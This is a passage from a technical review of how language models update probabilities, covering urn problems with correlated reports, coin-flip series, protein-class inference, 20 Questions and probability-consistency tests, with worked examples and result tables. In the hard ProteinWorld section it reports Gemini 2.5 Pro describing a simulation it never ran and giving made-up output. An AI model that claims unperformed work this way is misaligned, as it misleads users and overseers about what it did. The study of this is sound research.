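| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The last column is in units of one independent report. At δ = 0 the source is always right and all errors occur afterwards, so its three reports are independent despite the shared label. At δ = 1 the reports repeat the source perfectly, so the second and third add nothing. At any δ where the reports can disagree, a two-to-one split counts as exactly one report for the majority side.

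The model receives the prior, r, δ, a and e, along with an explanation of how the reports arise, and must give the probability that the state is 1. There are 744 worlds at each level of dependence, 2,976 in all. Shao and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan on 28 October 2026, before collecting the main data. They score each answer by its excess Brier score.

### One world by hand

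In one of these worlds the prior is 0.5 and δ is 0.3, so a = 0.749 and e = 0.1988. Source F reports 1 three times. Source B reports 1, then 0, then 1.

Source F's reading could have been 1 or 0, and the calculation has to allow for both. A reading of 1 produces three reports of 1 with probability 0.8012³ = 0.514, and a reading of 0 does so with probability 0.1988³ = 0.008. Weighting these by the chance that the reading matches the state gives

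P(three 1s | state 1) = 0.749 × 0.514 + 0.251 × 0.008 = 0.387

P(three 1s | state 0) = 0.251 × 0.514 + 0.749 × 0.008 = 0.135

The likelihood ratio from source F is 2.87. The same steps give a ratio of 0.1035/0.0557 = 1.86 for a single report from source B. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 2.87 × 1.86 = 5.33 and the exact posterior probability is 0.842.

Someone who treats all six reports as independent counts five reports of 1 and one of 0. The 0 cancels one of the 1s, and the remaining four give odds of 1.86⁴, about 11.9, and a probability of 0.922. That answer has an excess of 0.0065, while ignoring the reports and answering 0.5 has an excess of 0.117. Double counting therefore produces a much smaller excess here than ignoring the reports, though its excess would be larger if the reports were more dependent.

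### How close four models came

The main panel has two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their average excess Brier scores are below, with those of two simple programs for comparison. For the program that always repeats the prior, the excess is its expected Brier score (0.2083 on average over the three priors) minus the Bayes risk.

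| Excess at dependence of | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 | 0.0473 | 0.0426 | 0.0293 |
| Program: count all six as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Program: repeat the prior | 0.0752 | 0.0540 | 0.0422 | 0.0305 |
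| Bayes risk | 0.1331 | 0.1543 | 0.1661 | 0.1778 |

Opus was within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 of the 2,976 worlds, and Sol was in 2,975. These results make systematic bias implausible, at least for problems of this type.

Haiku overweighted sources whose reports agreed. When Shao and colleagues fitted weights to its answers, three agreeing reports had a weight of 2.9 when they were fully dependent and the right weight was 1. That is close to the 3 that pure double counting would give. But Haiku also gave them a weight of 3.9 when they were independent and the right weight was 3, so double counting can't be its only problem.

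Luna erred in the other direction. Its most common answer was the prior, which it gave in 1,578 of 2,972 valid answers. The prior is sometimes correct, because the two sources can cancel each other out. In a subset of 998 worlds, the prior was correct in 276, and Luna gave it in 541. Overall, Luna's excess was close to that of the program that ignores the reports, and was clearly lower only at δ = 0.3.

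Each model answered each prompt once, so these averages combine stable tendencies with noise. Luna's answers in particular fit any set of fixed weights poorly, so "conservative" describes its average behaviour better than its individual answers.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish new evidence from reworded old evidence. In 240 worlds they replaced one report with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of an earlier one, labelled as such. Replacing a new report with a copy changed Opus's and Sol's probabilities by the correct amount, and paraphrasing made almost no difference to them. Haiku's probabilities changed by 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct amount, varying with the dependence and the layout. For Luna the effect was too noisy to distinguish from zero.

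Two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, double counted badly. At full dependence, the excess was 0.097 for Qwen and 0.084 for Gemma, far worse than if they had ignored the reports. Listing the reports under source headings, without changing the evidence, cut Qwen's excess to 0.062 but roughly doubled Gemma's to 0.166. These two models ran with a slightly different prompt that told them not to show any reasoning, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the other four.

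The study's preregistered main family had two tests. The first measured whether the models change the relative weight of agreeing and split sources as the dependence changes. The measure is 0 for a model that ignores dependence and 0.428 for the exact posterior. The four-model average was 0.259 (95% interval 0.182 to 0.337), but it is a poor guide to any one model, because Opus and Sol account for most of it and the intervals for Haiku and Luna both include zero. The second test compared how much source headings help at full dependence and at none, and found no detectable difference.

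### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by adding a sentence to the same prompts that told the model to "use only its earliest original report" for each source and ignore the other lines. In the world worked by hand, the earliest reports from F and B are both 1, so this rule gives odds of 1.86² and an answer of 0.775, instead of the exact 0.842.

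The rule is exact when δ is 1, because the reports it ignores carry no information. At δ = 0 it ignores four useful reports out of six, and a program that follows it has an average excess of 0.044. Its result also depends on the order in which the reports happen to arrive. If source B's single 0 had come first, the two earliest reports would have cancelled out and the rule would have given 0.5.

The change in excess Brier score when each model received the instruction was as follows. Negative numbers are improvements.

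| Change at dependence of | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.0440 | +0.0228 | +0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.0441 | +0.0230 | +0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.0295 | +0.0066 | −0.0095 | −0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.0140 | −0.0022 | −0.0047 | −0.0030 |

Opus and Sol followed the prompt's instruction in every world. They had been giving the exact posterior, so switching to a cruder rule added that rule's full error to their Brier scores. The increase of 0.044 is about a third of the Bayes risk at that level. Someone betting on the state the model called more likely would win about 7 percentage points less often. The increase came from following a bad instruction accurately, not from any meaningful decline in the models' updating.

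Haiku also followed the rule, matching its output in 2,805 worlds. The instruction hurt where the rule was worse than Haiku's own answers and helped where it was better, with the switch between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6. Following the rule still requires combining a prior with two independent reports, so Haiku can evidently do that calculation almost every time. Its difficulty was with the harder sum over the sources' hidden readings, or perhaps with identifying that such a sum was needed.

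Luna is the strange case, since it benefited from a rule that it didn't follow. At δ = 0 it matched the rule's output in 165 of 744 worlds, and in 164 of those the rule's output was just the prior. Where the two differed, it matched the rule once in 415 worlds. Shao and colleagues account for the gain by splitting up the excess. If η is the gap between the model's answer and the rule's answer, then

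excess = rule's excess + average of η² + 2 × average of η × (rule's answer − exact posterior)

For Luna this comes to 0.0441 + 0.0341 − 0.0134 = 0.0648, down from 0.0789 without the instruction. The last term is negative because when Luna departed from the rule, it tended to move towards the exact posterior. It is less clear why the instruction helped. Luna repeated the prior less often with it, possibly because two reports that are each 65% reliable are easier to handle than six reports and two hidden readings. At the other three levels the 95% interval for Luna's improvement includes zero, so only the improvement at δ = 0 is reasonably secure.

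Ranking the four models only by whether they obeyed the instruction would put Opus and Sol at the top and Luna at the bottom at δ = 0, which is almost the reverse of the correct order. A better instruction would also help. Taking the majority report from each source has less than half the error of taking the earliest at δ = 0 (0.019). Shao and colleagues also tried a note without numbers that warned against both over-counting and under-counting. It never raised any of the four models' excess by more than about 0.0002, but it didn't help much either.

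### What stated probabilities leave out

The gap between Opus and Sol on one side and Haiku and Luna on the other could come from reasoning mode or model size, and the study can't separate the two. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning mode on, at low effort, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. Opus and Sol are also presumably much larger. Neither company publishes sizes, but Opus costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku, and Sol costs 20 times as much as Luna. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that switch reasoning on and off within one model.

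The results strongly suggest that room to calculate improves accuracy. With reasoning mode off, Haiku could still write out some working before its answer and averaged 189 tokens. Luna averaged 18, barely enough for the answer. In a follow-up on 998 of the worlds, Shao and colleagues told all four models not to write any reasoning. Haiku's output fell to 15 tokens, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75. Sol, which could still reason without showing it, was exact in 996 of 997 valid answers. The follow-up ran later than the main study, so an unannounced change to the models could have contributed, but the missing working probably explains a drop that large.

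A more basic objection is that stating every number reduces the problem to arithmetic. Opus and Sol were given a, e and a description of how the reports arose, so they only had to set up the sums and compute them. The design states every number partly to rule out wrong assumptions about the sources as an explanation, so Luna's failure must come from how it used or reported the numbers it was given. Success is less informative, because urn problems are a standard textbook exercise and a model may be applying a familiar template. Mu and colleagues rewrote theirs as a story about fish in ponds and got similar results. That makes recall of the wording less likely, but the problem has the same structure, so a model could still be using the template.

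Shao and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the stated numbers by withholding a, e and δ in the same 998 worlds. The prompt still gave the prior and r, but described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus matched the full-information posterior in 319 worlds and Sol in 435; both had matched it in all 998 when the prompt gave the numbers. These counts overstate the models' performance, because in 276 of the worlds the evidence cancels out and the prior is correct whatever the missing numbers are. But nobody could have computed the exact posterior from that prompt, so the misses aren't errors of inference.

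At the second and third levels of dependence, Sol's fitted weights for three agreeing reports were 1.71 and 1.23, close to the 1.70 and 1.27 implied by the hidden numbers. Opus's were 1.86 and 1.36. Both models judged sensibly how much correlated reports should count from a single word of description, which takes more than arithmetic. Haiku's weights were about 2.2 at both levels and Luna's about 0.3, so neither made much use of the word.

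## Evidence that arrives step by step

The urn problems gave a model all its evidence at once. In a conversation, evidence such as symptoms, search results or test scores arrives over many messages, and the model should update its probability each time. Researchers can then compare each probability with the one an ideal Bayesian would have given. This reveals errors that may not show in the final answer, and it tests whether the model still uses earlier evidence when new evidence comes in.

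### A coin of unknown bias

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used about the simplest series possible, the flips of a coin whose bias the model has to work out. Their reference treats prior beliefs about the coin as imaginary earlier flips. A prior written Beta(a, b) counts as a heads and b tails already seen, so after h heads in n real flips the probability that the next flip is heads is

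(a + h)/(a + b + n)

Beta(1, 1) makes every bias equally likely. The table follows three forecasters through one head and three tails.

| Probability of heads | Start | After H | After T | After T | After T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Beta(7, 3) prior | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Beta(1, 1) prior, old counts halved at each flip | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

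The first two forecasters follow Bayes' rule exactly and disagree only because the second started with a prior that favored heads. Their forecasts are 24 percentage points apart after four flips. After 100 flips with 20 heads, the forecasts would be 21% and 25%, so a bad prior causes most of its error early. The third forecaster has a good prior but updates badly because it keeps forgetting earlier flips.

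Gupta and colleagues read token probabilities from small models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models the start of a sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 wordings, and recorded the probabilities that "heads" or "tails" came next. For models that split "tails" into two tokens, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens. They then rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.42 to heads and 0.18 to tails, its rescaled probability of heads is 0.70.

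Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no coin flips. Adding flips to the prompt moved the models' estimates towards the true bias, and three flips were enough to make a clear difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the deviations from the exact posterior came mainly from poor priors rather than poor updating.

Their own results suggest that conclusion is too generous. They also told the models what percentage of flips land on heads, which is about as strong as evidence about a coin can be. The pretrained-only models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mostly when the percentage was close to 0% or 100%. Even after a hundred flips, enough to outweigh most priors, the models' probabilities still differed from the true bias.

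Gupta and colleagues tested models on a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ordinary Beta updating did not fit the models' probabilities, so the researchers multiplied the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 gives Bayes' rule for a coin whose bias never changes, and the third row of the table uses 0.5. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Over a long series, the latest flip contributes a share of 1 − γ to the estimate, which is 69% for the Gemma model and 9% for the Mistral model. Under Bayes' rule for a coin whose bias never changes, the fiftieth flip contributes about 2%.

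Discounting old flips can be reasonable, because someone who suspects that a coin may change should trust recent flips more, and this coin did change. But a forecaster who takes two-thirds of the estimate from one flip would have to expect the coin to change nearly every time. Mistral's slow forgetting is therefore easy to defend as the result of an unusual prior, unlike Gemma's faster forgetting.

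*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on a similar coin. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. (*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) uses the name BayesBench for an unrelated score.) The models received 100 flips, one per message, and each question included the running totals of heads and tails. Small models' probabilities stayed too close to 50%, while those of large models often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The average error of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was between 7 and 25 percentage points, depending on the coin.

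Samanta and colleagues interpret the large models' behaviour as over-updating, and call the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta's team found "highly circumstantial". It seems at least as likely that the models were giving their best guess at the next flip, not its probability. Samanta's team told them to predict the flip and answer only A or B. If 75% of flips have been heads, the best guess is heads every time, so a model that puts 99% on the letter for heads may be guessing well. Larger models would probably do this more, because they are better at following instructions. Samanta's team ran each question with the letters both ways round and averaged the results, which cancels a preference for one letter but can't distinguish a best guess from a probability. Gupta's team used unfinished sentences, which come closer to eliciting a frequency, at least from models that have only been pretrained.

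The number of flips in each message also affected the error, although the exact posterior depends only on the total numbers of heads and tails. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all 100 in one message. An average squared error is never less than the square of the average error, so the first two figures imply excess Brier scores of at least 0.070 and 0.023. Grouping the flips differently had less effect on larger models.

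### From a hidden type to a prediction

The second of the three BayesBench tasks separates the quantity to infer from the quantity to predict, which are the same number with a coin. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of film viewer from real ratings in the MovieLens dataset. The model sees 50 ratings from one user, one at a time, and gives a probability for each type and for each star rating the user might give another film. Labels such as "Item 14" replace the titles, so knowledge of films doesn't help. Applying Bayes' rule with the fitted probabilities identifies the right type 82% of the time after 20 ratings, compared with 25% by chance.

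The table gives the average distance from the exact probabilities on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap. (It is half the sum of the absolute differences, times 100.)

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
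| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models came closer to the exact probabilities for the type but were mostly further from those for the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer a hidden quantity without reliably using it to predict.

The right-hand column is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The prompt gives each type's average ratings, while the reference uses the full distribution of stars, so Samanta and colleagues treat the reference as an upper bound. A bigger handicap is that the prompt leaves out the film the model has to predict. The reference includes each type's ratings of that film, but the model has to infer them from whatever genre labels the film shares with others, and the experiment also replaces the genres with labels like "Feature D". The best-guess problem applies here too. If four stars is the likeliest rating,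 with an exact probability of 40%, a model that puts all its probability on four stars still has a distance of 60.

A comparison that doesn't use the reference is more convincing. The researchers told each model which type it had judged most likely, then asked for the rating again. This should not help a model that was already using its own inference. Several models' predictions improved, although the gains were modest and uneven.

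In the third task, the evidence comes from a person who may slant it. Simulated patients may exaggerate or play down their symptoms, and posters from a Reddit forum describe a quarrel in a way that blames or justifies themselves. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly constant as the patient described more symptoms. Even when patients reported accurately, models rated between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases as "emergency". In the quarrels, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they chatted with the poster than when they only read the same facts. These results show that the models' answers were inaccurate, but not how far any single update was from Bayes' rule, because nobody can compute an exact posterior for free text like this.

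### Proteins and animals

Filbry and colleagues avoid the best-guess problem in their protein task by explicitly asking for the whole probability distribution. In the simple version of this task, ProteinWorld, each invented protein class has a stated mean and variance for every attribute, and each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. The main tests used five such worlds with eight classes each. Each class was the correct answer once per world, for a total of 40 runs of six experiments each.

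A smaller world with four classes shows the calculation. The prior is equal for all four, and an experiment reports that the "Helix-Torsion Index" is −1.466. The likelihood under each class is the height of its bell curve at that value:

exp[−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)] / √(2πσ²)

The likelihood is 0.354 for the class Xylocorein (mean −0.784, variance 0.430) and 0.012 for Nebulase (mean 0.943, variance 0.808). It is practically zero for the other two classes. With equal priors, the posterior probability of Xylocorein is its share of the total likelihood, 0.354/0.366, or 96.7%.

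Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7% with its reasoning mode off. It ranked the classes correctly and ruled out the right two, but its odds for Xylocorein over Nebulase were 1.8 to 1, while the evidence supported 29 to 1. In log-odds, it used about a sixth of the evidence. The excess Brier score for the question "is it Xylocorein?" is 0.105.

This error was typical of the stronger models. Filbry and colleagues ran five models without reasoning, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior was large in all of them after only a few experiments. The weaker models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4, did no better than random guessing.

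A second measure compares the model with an ideal Bayesian agent that plays the same game and picks its own experiments. The researchers subtract the probability the model places on the true answer from the probability the ideal agent places on it. Without reasoning, this gap rose above 30 percentage points for every model. The gap reflects both the model's bad beliefs and the less useful experiments it picks because of them.

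The other environment is the game 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. There is no table of true answer probabilities, such as the chance of a yes to "Does it swim?" when the animal is a duck, so Filbry and colleagues build a self-consistent reference from the model's own probabilities. The model first proposes a list of candidate animals. In one set of prompts, it judges whether each animal fits all the answers so far, and the researchers rescale these judgements into a posterior. In another set, it gives the probability of each single answer for each animal, and they multiply these probabilities to get the reference.

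Suppose ten answers each have a probability of 0.99 for a penguin and 0.90 for a duck. The products are 0.90 and 0.35, so the penguin should get 72%. If the model instead rates the overall fit at a reasonable-sounding 0.95 for the penguin and 0.90 for the duck, the rescaled posterior is almost even. An overall rating like this fails to compound the small doubts from each answer. Without reasoning, all five models again drifted far from the reference, and the weaker ones ended up placing almost no probability on the right animal.

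### What reasoning mode and code execution changed

Three of the five models (two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B) have a reasoning mode. Turning it on brought their divergence on the simple protein task close to zero, regardless of how many experiments they were given. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout, and gave exactly 96.7% in the four-class example.

The improvement in 20 Questions was also large but less complete. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for about ten questions, then drifted. Some of the improvement may come from how the probabilities were elicited, because Filbry and colleagues read the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" from non-reasoning models but had reasoning models write the number out. This is less of a problem for the protein results, because that task requires writing out a full distribution.

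Gemma's reasoning text strongly suggests that reasoning replaces a quick guess with a calculation, rather than repairing the model's inference. The model lists the classes, copies out the means and variances, writes down the formula for the bell curve, works through it class by class and then normalises. The remaining errors are arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of tokens before the last step. After reaching the right answer, the models often used thousands more tokens to check it.

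If reasoning helps by letting the model calculate, it should help much less when the calculation is too hard to do by hand. The hard version of ProteinWorld tests this. Its attributes depend on one another in non-linear ways and its experiments are noisy, so finding a likelihood means averaging over every combination of attributes a protein might have. No formula gives the answer, and the reference comes from simulation. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are its answers in one four-class world after two experiments, with both scores calculated from them.

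| | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Excess Brier score, summed over classes | 0 | 0.467 | 0.186 | 0.0004 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.07 | 4.89 | 0.001 |

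With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a random simulation, which it had no way to run. It described a simulation as if it had run one, reported made-up output and put 85% on a class whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each class. It wrongly concluded that two classes couldn't have produced the results and gave them zero probability, although their attributes vary enough that they could have. Gemma 4 31B, also limited to reasoning, recognised that it couldn't run code and used rough approximations from the start.

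The Brier score penalizes the invented simulation more than the two zeros, because the model gave Somatoplexin far too much probability. The KL divergence penalizes the two zeros far more, even though Filbry and colleagues clip probabilities at one in a million. They chose KL divergence because a scientist who rules out a plausible hypothesis too early may never return to it.

Given a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per class and came within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference everywhere. Across all runs, using code brought both the divergence and the gap to the ideal agent close to zero. Gemini had already understood the problem but had lacked a way to carry out the calculation.

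So reasoning mode seems mostly to replace the model's quick guess. When the model has to reply at once, it still makes that guess, and the odds are still wrong by a factor of sixteen. Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves more than arithmetic. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, a reasoning model weighted correlated reports sensibly when it had only a word such as "moderate" to guide it. But if reasoning had improved the model's ability to judge evidence, one would expect at least a decent rough estimate on the hard proteins, and reasoning without code did not produce one.

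For a user with a good reasoning model and a code tool, the distinction may not matter much. Filbry and colleagues compared three reasoning models with BED-LLM, a system that uses the model only to estimate the probability of a single yes or no answer and does the rest of the Bayesian calculation outside it. When the models played the whole game of 20 Questions in their own reasoning, they identified as many animals as BED-LLM did, and more at some stages.

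The distinction matters more when a belief has to guide a choice. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. A red has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of the pressed button being the biased one, and a green has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One red therefore raises that button's probability from 25% to 37.5%, while one green lowers it from 25% to 6.25%, and it takes almost three reds to cancel a green.

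A perfect player wins 67.8% of games, because random covers on the buttons and short games limit what anyone can learn. Guiomar and colleagues divide each player's shortfall from that rate into inference loss and sampling loss. Inference loss is what the player would gain by naming the most probable button given the evidence it had collected. Sampling loss is the further gain from collecting better evidence.

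| Percentage points lost | Sampling | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Moving the eight models from low to high reasoning effort cut their inference loss by 10.9 points but their sampling loss by only 3.0. The difference is odd, because the best sampling rule in this game is to press whichever available button is currently most probable, and a model that can work out the final answer already has what it needs to follow this rule. The models also reasoned at length about sampling. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling and only 2,000 to 5,000 on the final inference. Perhaps the models treated sampling as a task that required exploration. Whatever the reason, they could compute a posterior when asked for one but did not always use it to choose which button to press.

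These losses, like the efficiency scores for the cages, measure choices and not stated probabilities.

### Consistency under betting

A posterior can match Bayes' rule only if the model's numbers obey the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues check this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in another it gave an 88% chance that China would not. Someone who bought a contract on each outcome at those prices, with each contract paying 1 if correct, would spend 1.23 and get back exactly 1.

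They looked for three kinds of inconsistency, with ten scenarios for each:

- An event and its opposite should add up to 100%, which the Taiwan answers fail to do.
- A less demanding event should be at least as probable as a more demanding one. Gemini gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas region and 80% to its controlling at least 75%.
- Two descriptions of one event should get one probability. Gemini gave 3% to a conflict between India and Pakistan causing at least 1,000 deaths, and 10% to the death toll reaching "four figures".

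When each question had its own conversation, violation rates were above 50% for nearly every combination of model and test. When the related questions followed one another in a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini, to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, and markedly for Qwen 2.5 32B.

The high rate is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Any deviation from 100% counts, so a pair that adds up to 99% fails just as the Taiwan pair does. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary between runs anyway, and at least one pair isn't a fair test, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Nor is the low rate very reassuring, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. Filbry and colleagues draw the suitably limited conclusion that models can apply the rules of probability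 but don't carry a common set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

In ProteinWorld, the model receives the prior and all the evidence together and writes one distribution, so it can make its probabilities consistent with each other. In 20 Questions, the posterior and the likelihoods come from separate prompts, so part of the divergence may come from disagreement between conversations rather than bad updating within one.

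### What long sequences add

More evidence makes a question easier for an ideal Bayesian, but how much it helped models depended heavily on whether they could reason. In the button game, Guiomar and colleagues estimate that success rose by 40 percentage points between games of 2 rounds and games of 15 for models with extended reasoning, but by only about 3 points for models that had to answer in a single token.

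One cause is unequal weighting of early and late evidence. Guiomar and colleagues fitted each player with a parameter that is zero when all evidence counts equally, positive when old evidence fades and negative when early evidence dominates. High scorers, including people, had values close to zero. Poor scorers often let old evidence fade, like Gupta's coin-flip models, or gave early evidence too much weight. In a sample game, GPT-OSS 20B with little reasoning kept favouring one button after the evidence had come to favour another, but it switched when it reasoned more. Giving an otherwise ideal player either bias raised its inference loss by 17 to 21 points.

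In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) found a related instability in a much more abstract task. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs more prior weight. Each model is given a hidden program's outputs for several inputs and predicts its next output. The researchers can compare this prediction with an exact posterior calculated from the list. Across 105 runs, models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly. Yet 45 of the 46 models with available token probabilities were further from the exact posterior than a program that types 0, 1 or "stop" at random.

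Ozelim and Zenil themselves say this headline result needs heavy qualification. The prompt doesn't mention the language or the prior, so a model that assigns different prior probabilities to programs will diverge from the reference even if it updates perfectly. The leading commercial models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, because their makers expose token probabilities only in those settings. In the part of the test where outputs appear one digit at a time, 89% of the divergence comes from predicting when the output ends. When only the digits are scored, 69 of 80 runs still do worse than the random typist, but by a much smaller margin. 39 of the 80 runs predicted the actual outputs better than the reference did, because the researchers chose the tasks for variety instead of drawing them from the prior.

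After one example, 69 of 81 runs were further from the posterior than they had been with none, apparently because the models committed too strongly to a single case. Later examples also made models lose answers they already had right, with 6,545 losses against 13,702 gains, or about one loss for every two gains. The reference lost a right answer once for every nine gains, only at the first or second example, and always recovered it. A Bayesian with a different prior could also lose a right answer for a while, so no single reversal proves bad updating. But a quarter of the tasks that a run solved at some point ended up wrong after eight examples, even though the examples contained no errors.

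A score taken only at the end doesn't show such wobbles. It can also miss a steady error, because a large error in log-odds can have little effect on the Brier score when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives every report 1.2 times its proper weight, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and all of them point to the truth from a prior of 50%. The excess Brier score is 0.0004 after one report and peaks at about 0.0016 after three or four. After fifteen it is under 0.00001, although the error in log-odds has grown fifteenfold. If later reports pointed the other way, the model would have to move its estimate back much further than one would expect from its score.

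How a system stores its beliefs can also affect its accuracy over many updates. Filbry and colleagues gave their models the original prior and the full list of results at every step, so a model could calculate each posterior from scratch and an arithmetic error need not affect later steps. An agent that kept only its latest posterior, to save space or tokens, would carry every error into the next update. If it rounded the probability of a still-possible hypothesis down to zero, as Gemini did with two of its proteins, no later evidence could raise it again, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result would always be zero.

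## Comparing a model's posterior with its own prior and likelihoods

Problems about coins, urns and invented proteins have exact posteriors because someone specified the probabilities. Nobody can specify the true probability that a negotiation ends in a deal, or that a stranger's favourite author is Jane Austen. Researchers can still check whether a model's answers to such questions are consistent by comparing its stated posterior with the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods, called the self-consistent reference.

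### Sums that should equal zero

An early test of this kind involved no updating. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should always give zero. For example,

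P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers broke these identities in the same systematic way that people's answers do. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like the one above, came out too high, and those with two came out higher still.

Pulling every answer towards 50% produces this pattern. Suppose the three true probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50%, and a model moves each a fifth of the way to 50%. It answers 34%, 26% and 50%, so the sum is 10 points instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pull is a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the model treats each question as a small sample and combines it with a prior centred on 50%. They accept that noise in the sample alone would produce the same pattern. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

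A model that answered 50% to every question would get exactly zero on any sum with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, so it would pass that part of the test even though its answers contain no information about the weather. Measures of updating can have the same weakness.

### Correlation between expected and observed updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updates in pretrained-only models from five families, taking the priors, likelihoods and posteriors from token probabilities. The prior for an author is the probability of the name after "My favourite author is". The posterior is the probability of the name when the text first mentions a taste, such as a preference for "social observers". The likelihood is the probability of the words "social observers" when the author's name comes first.

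The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between a model's observed updates and the updates expected from its own likelihoods under Bayes' rule. Each update compares two options, such as two authors. Suppose a model at first assigns Shakespeare twice the probability of Austen, and after the evidence assigns Austen 1.5 times the probability of Shakespeare. The odds for Austen have tripled, so the observed update is ln 3, or 1.10 in log-odds. If the model also makes the phrase "social observers" six times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the expected update is ln 6, or 1.79. The correlation here is calculated over 6,460 combinations of author pairs (or pairs from nine other categories), evidence and opening remarks.

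| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
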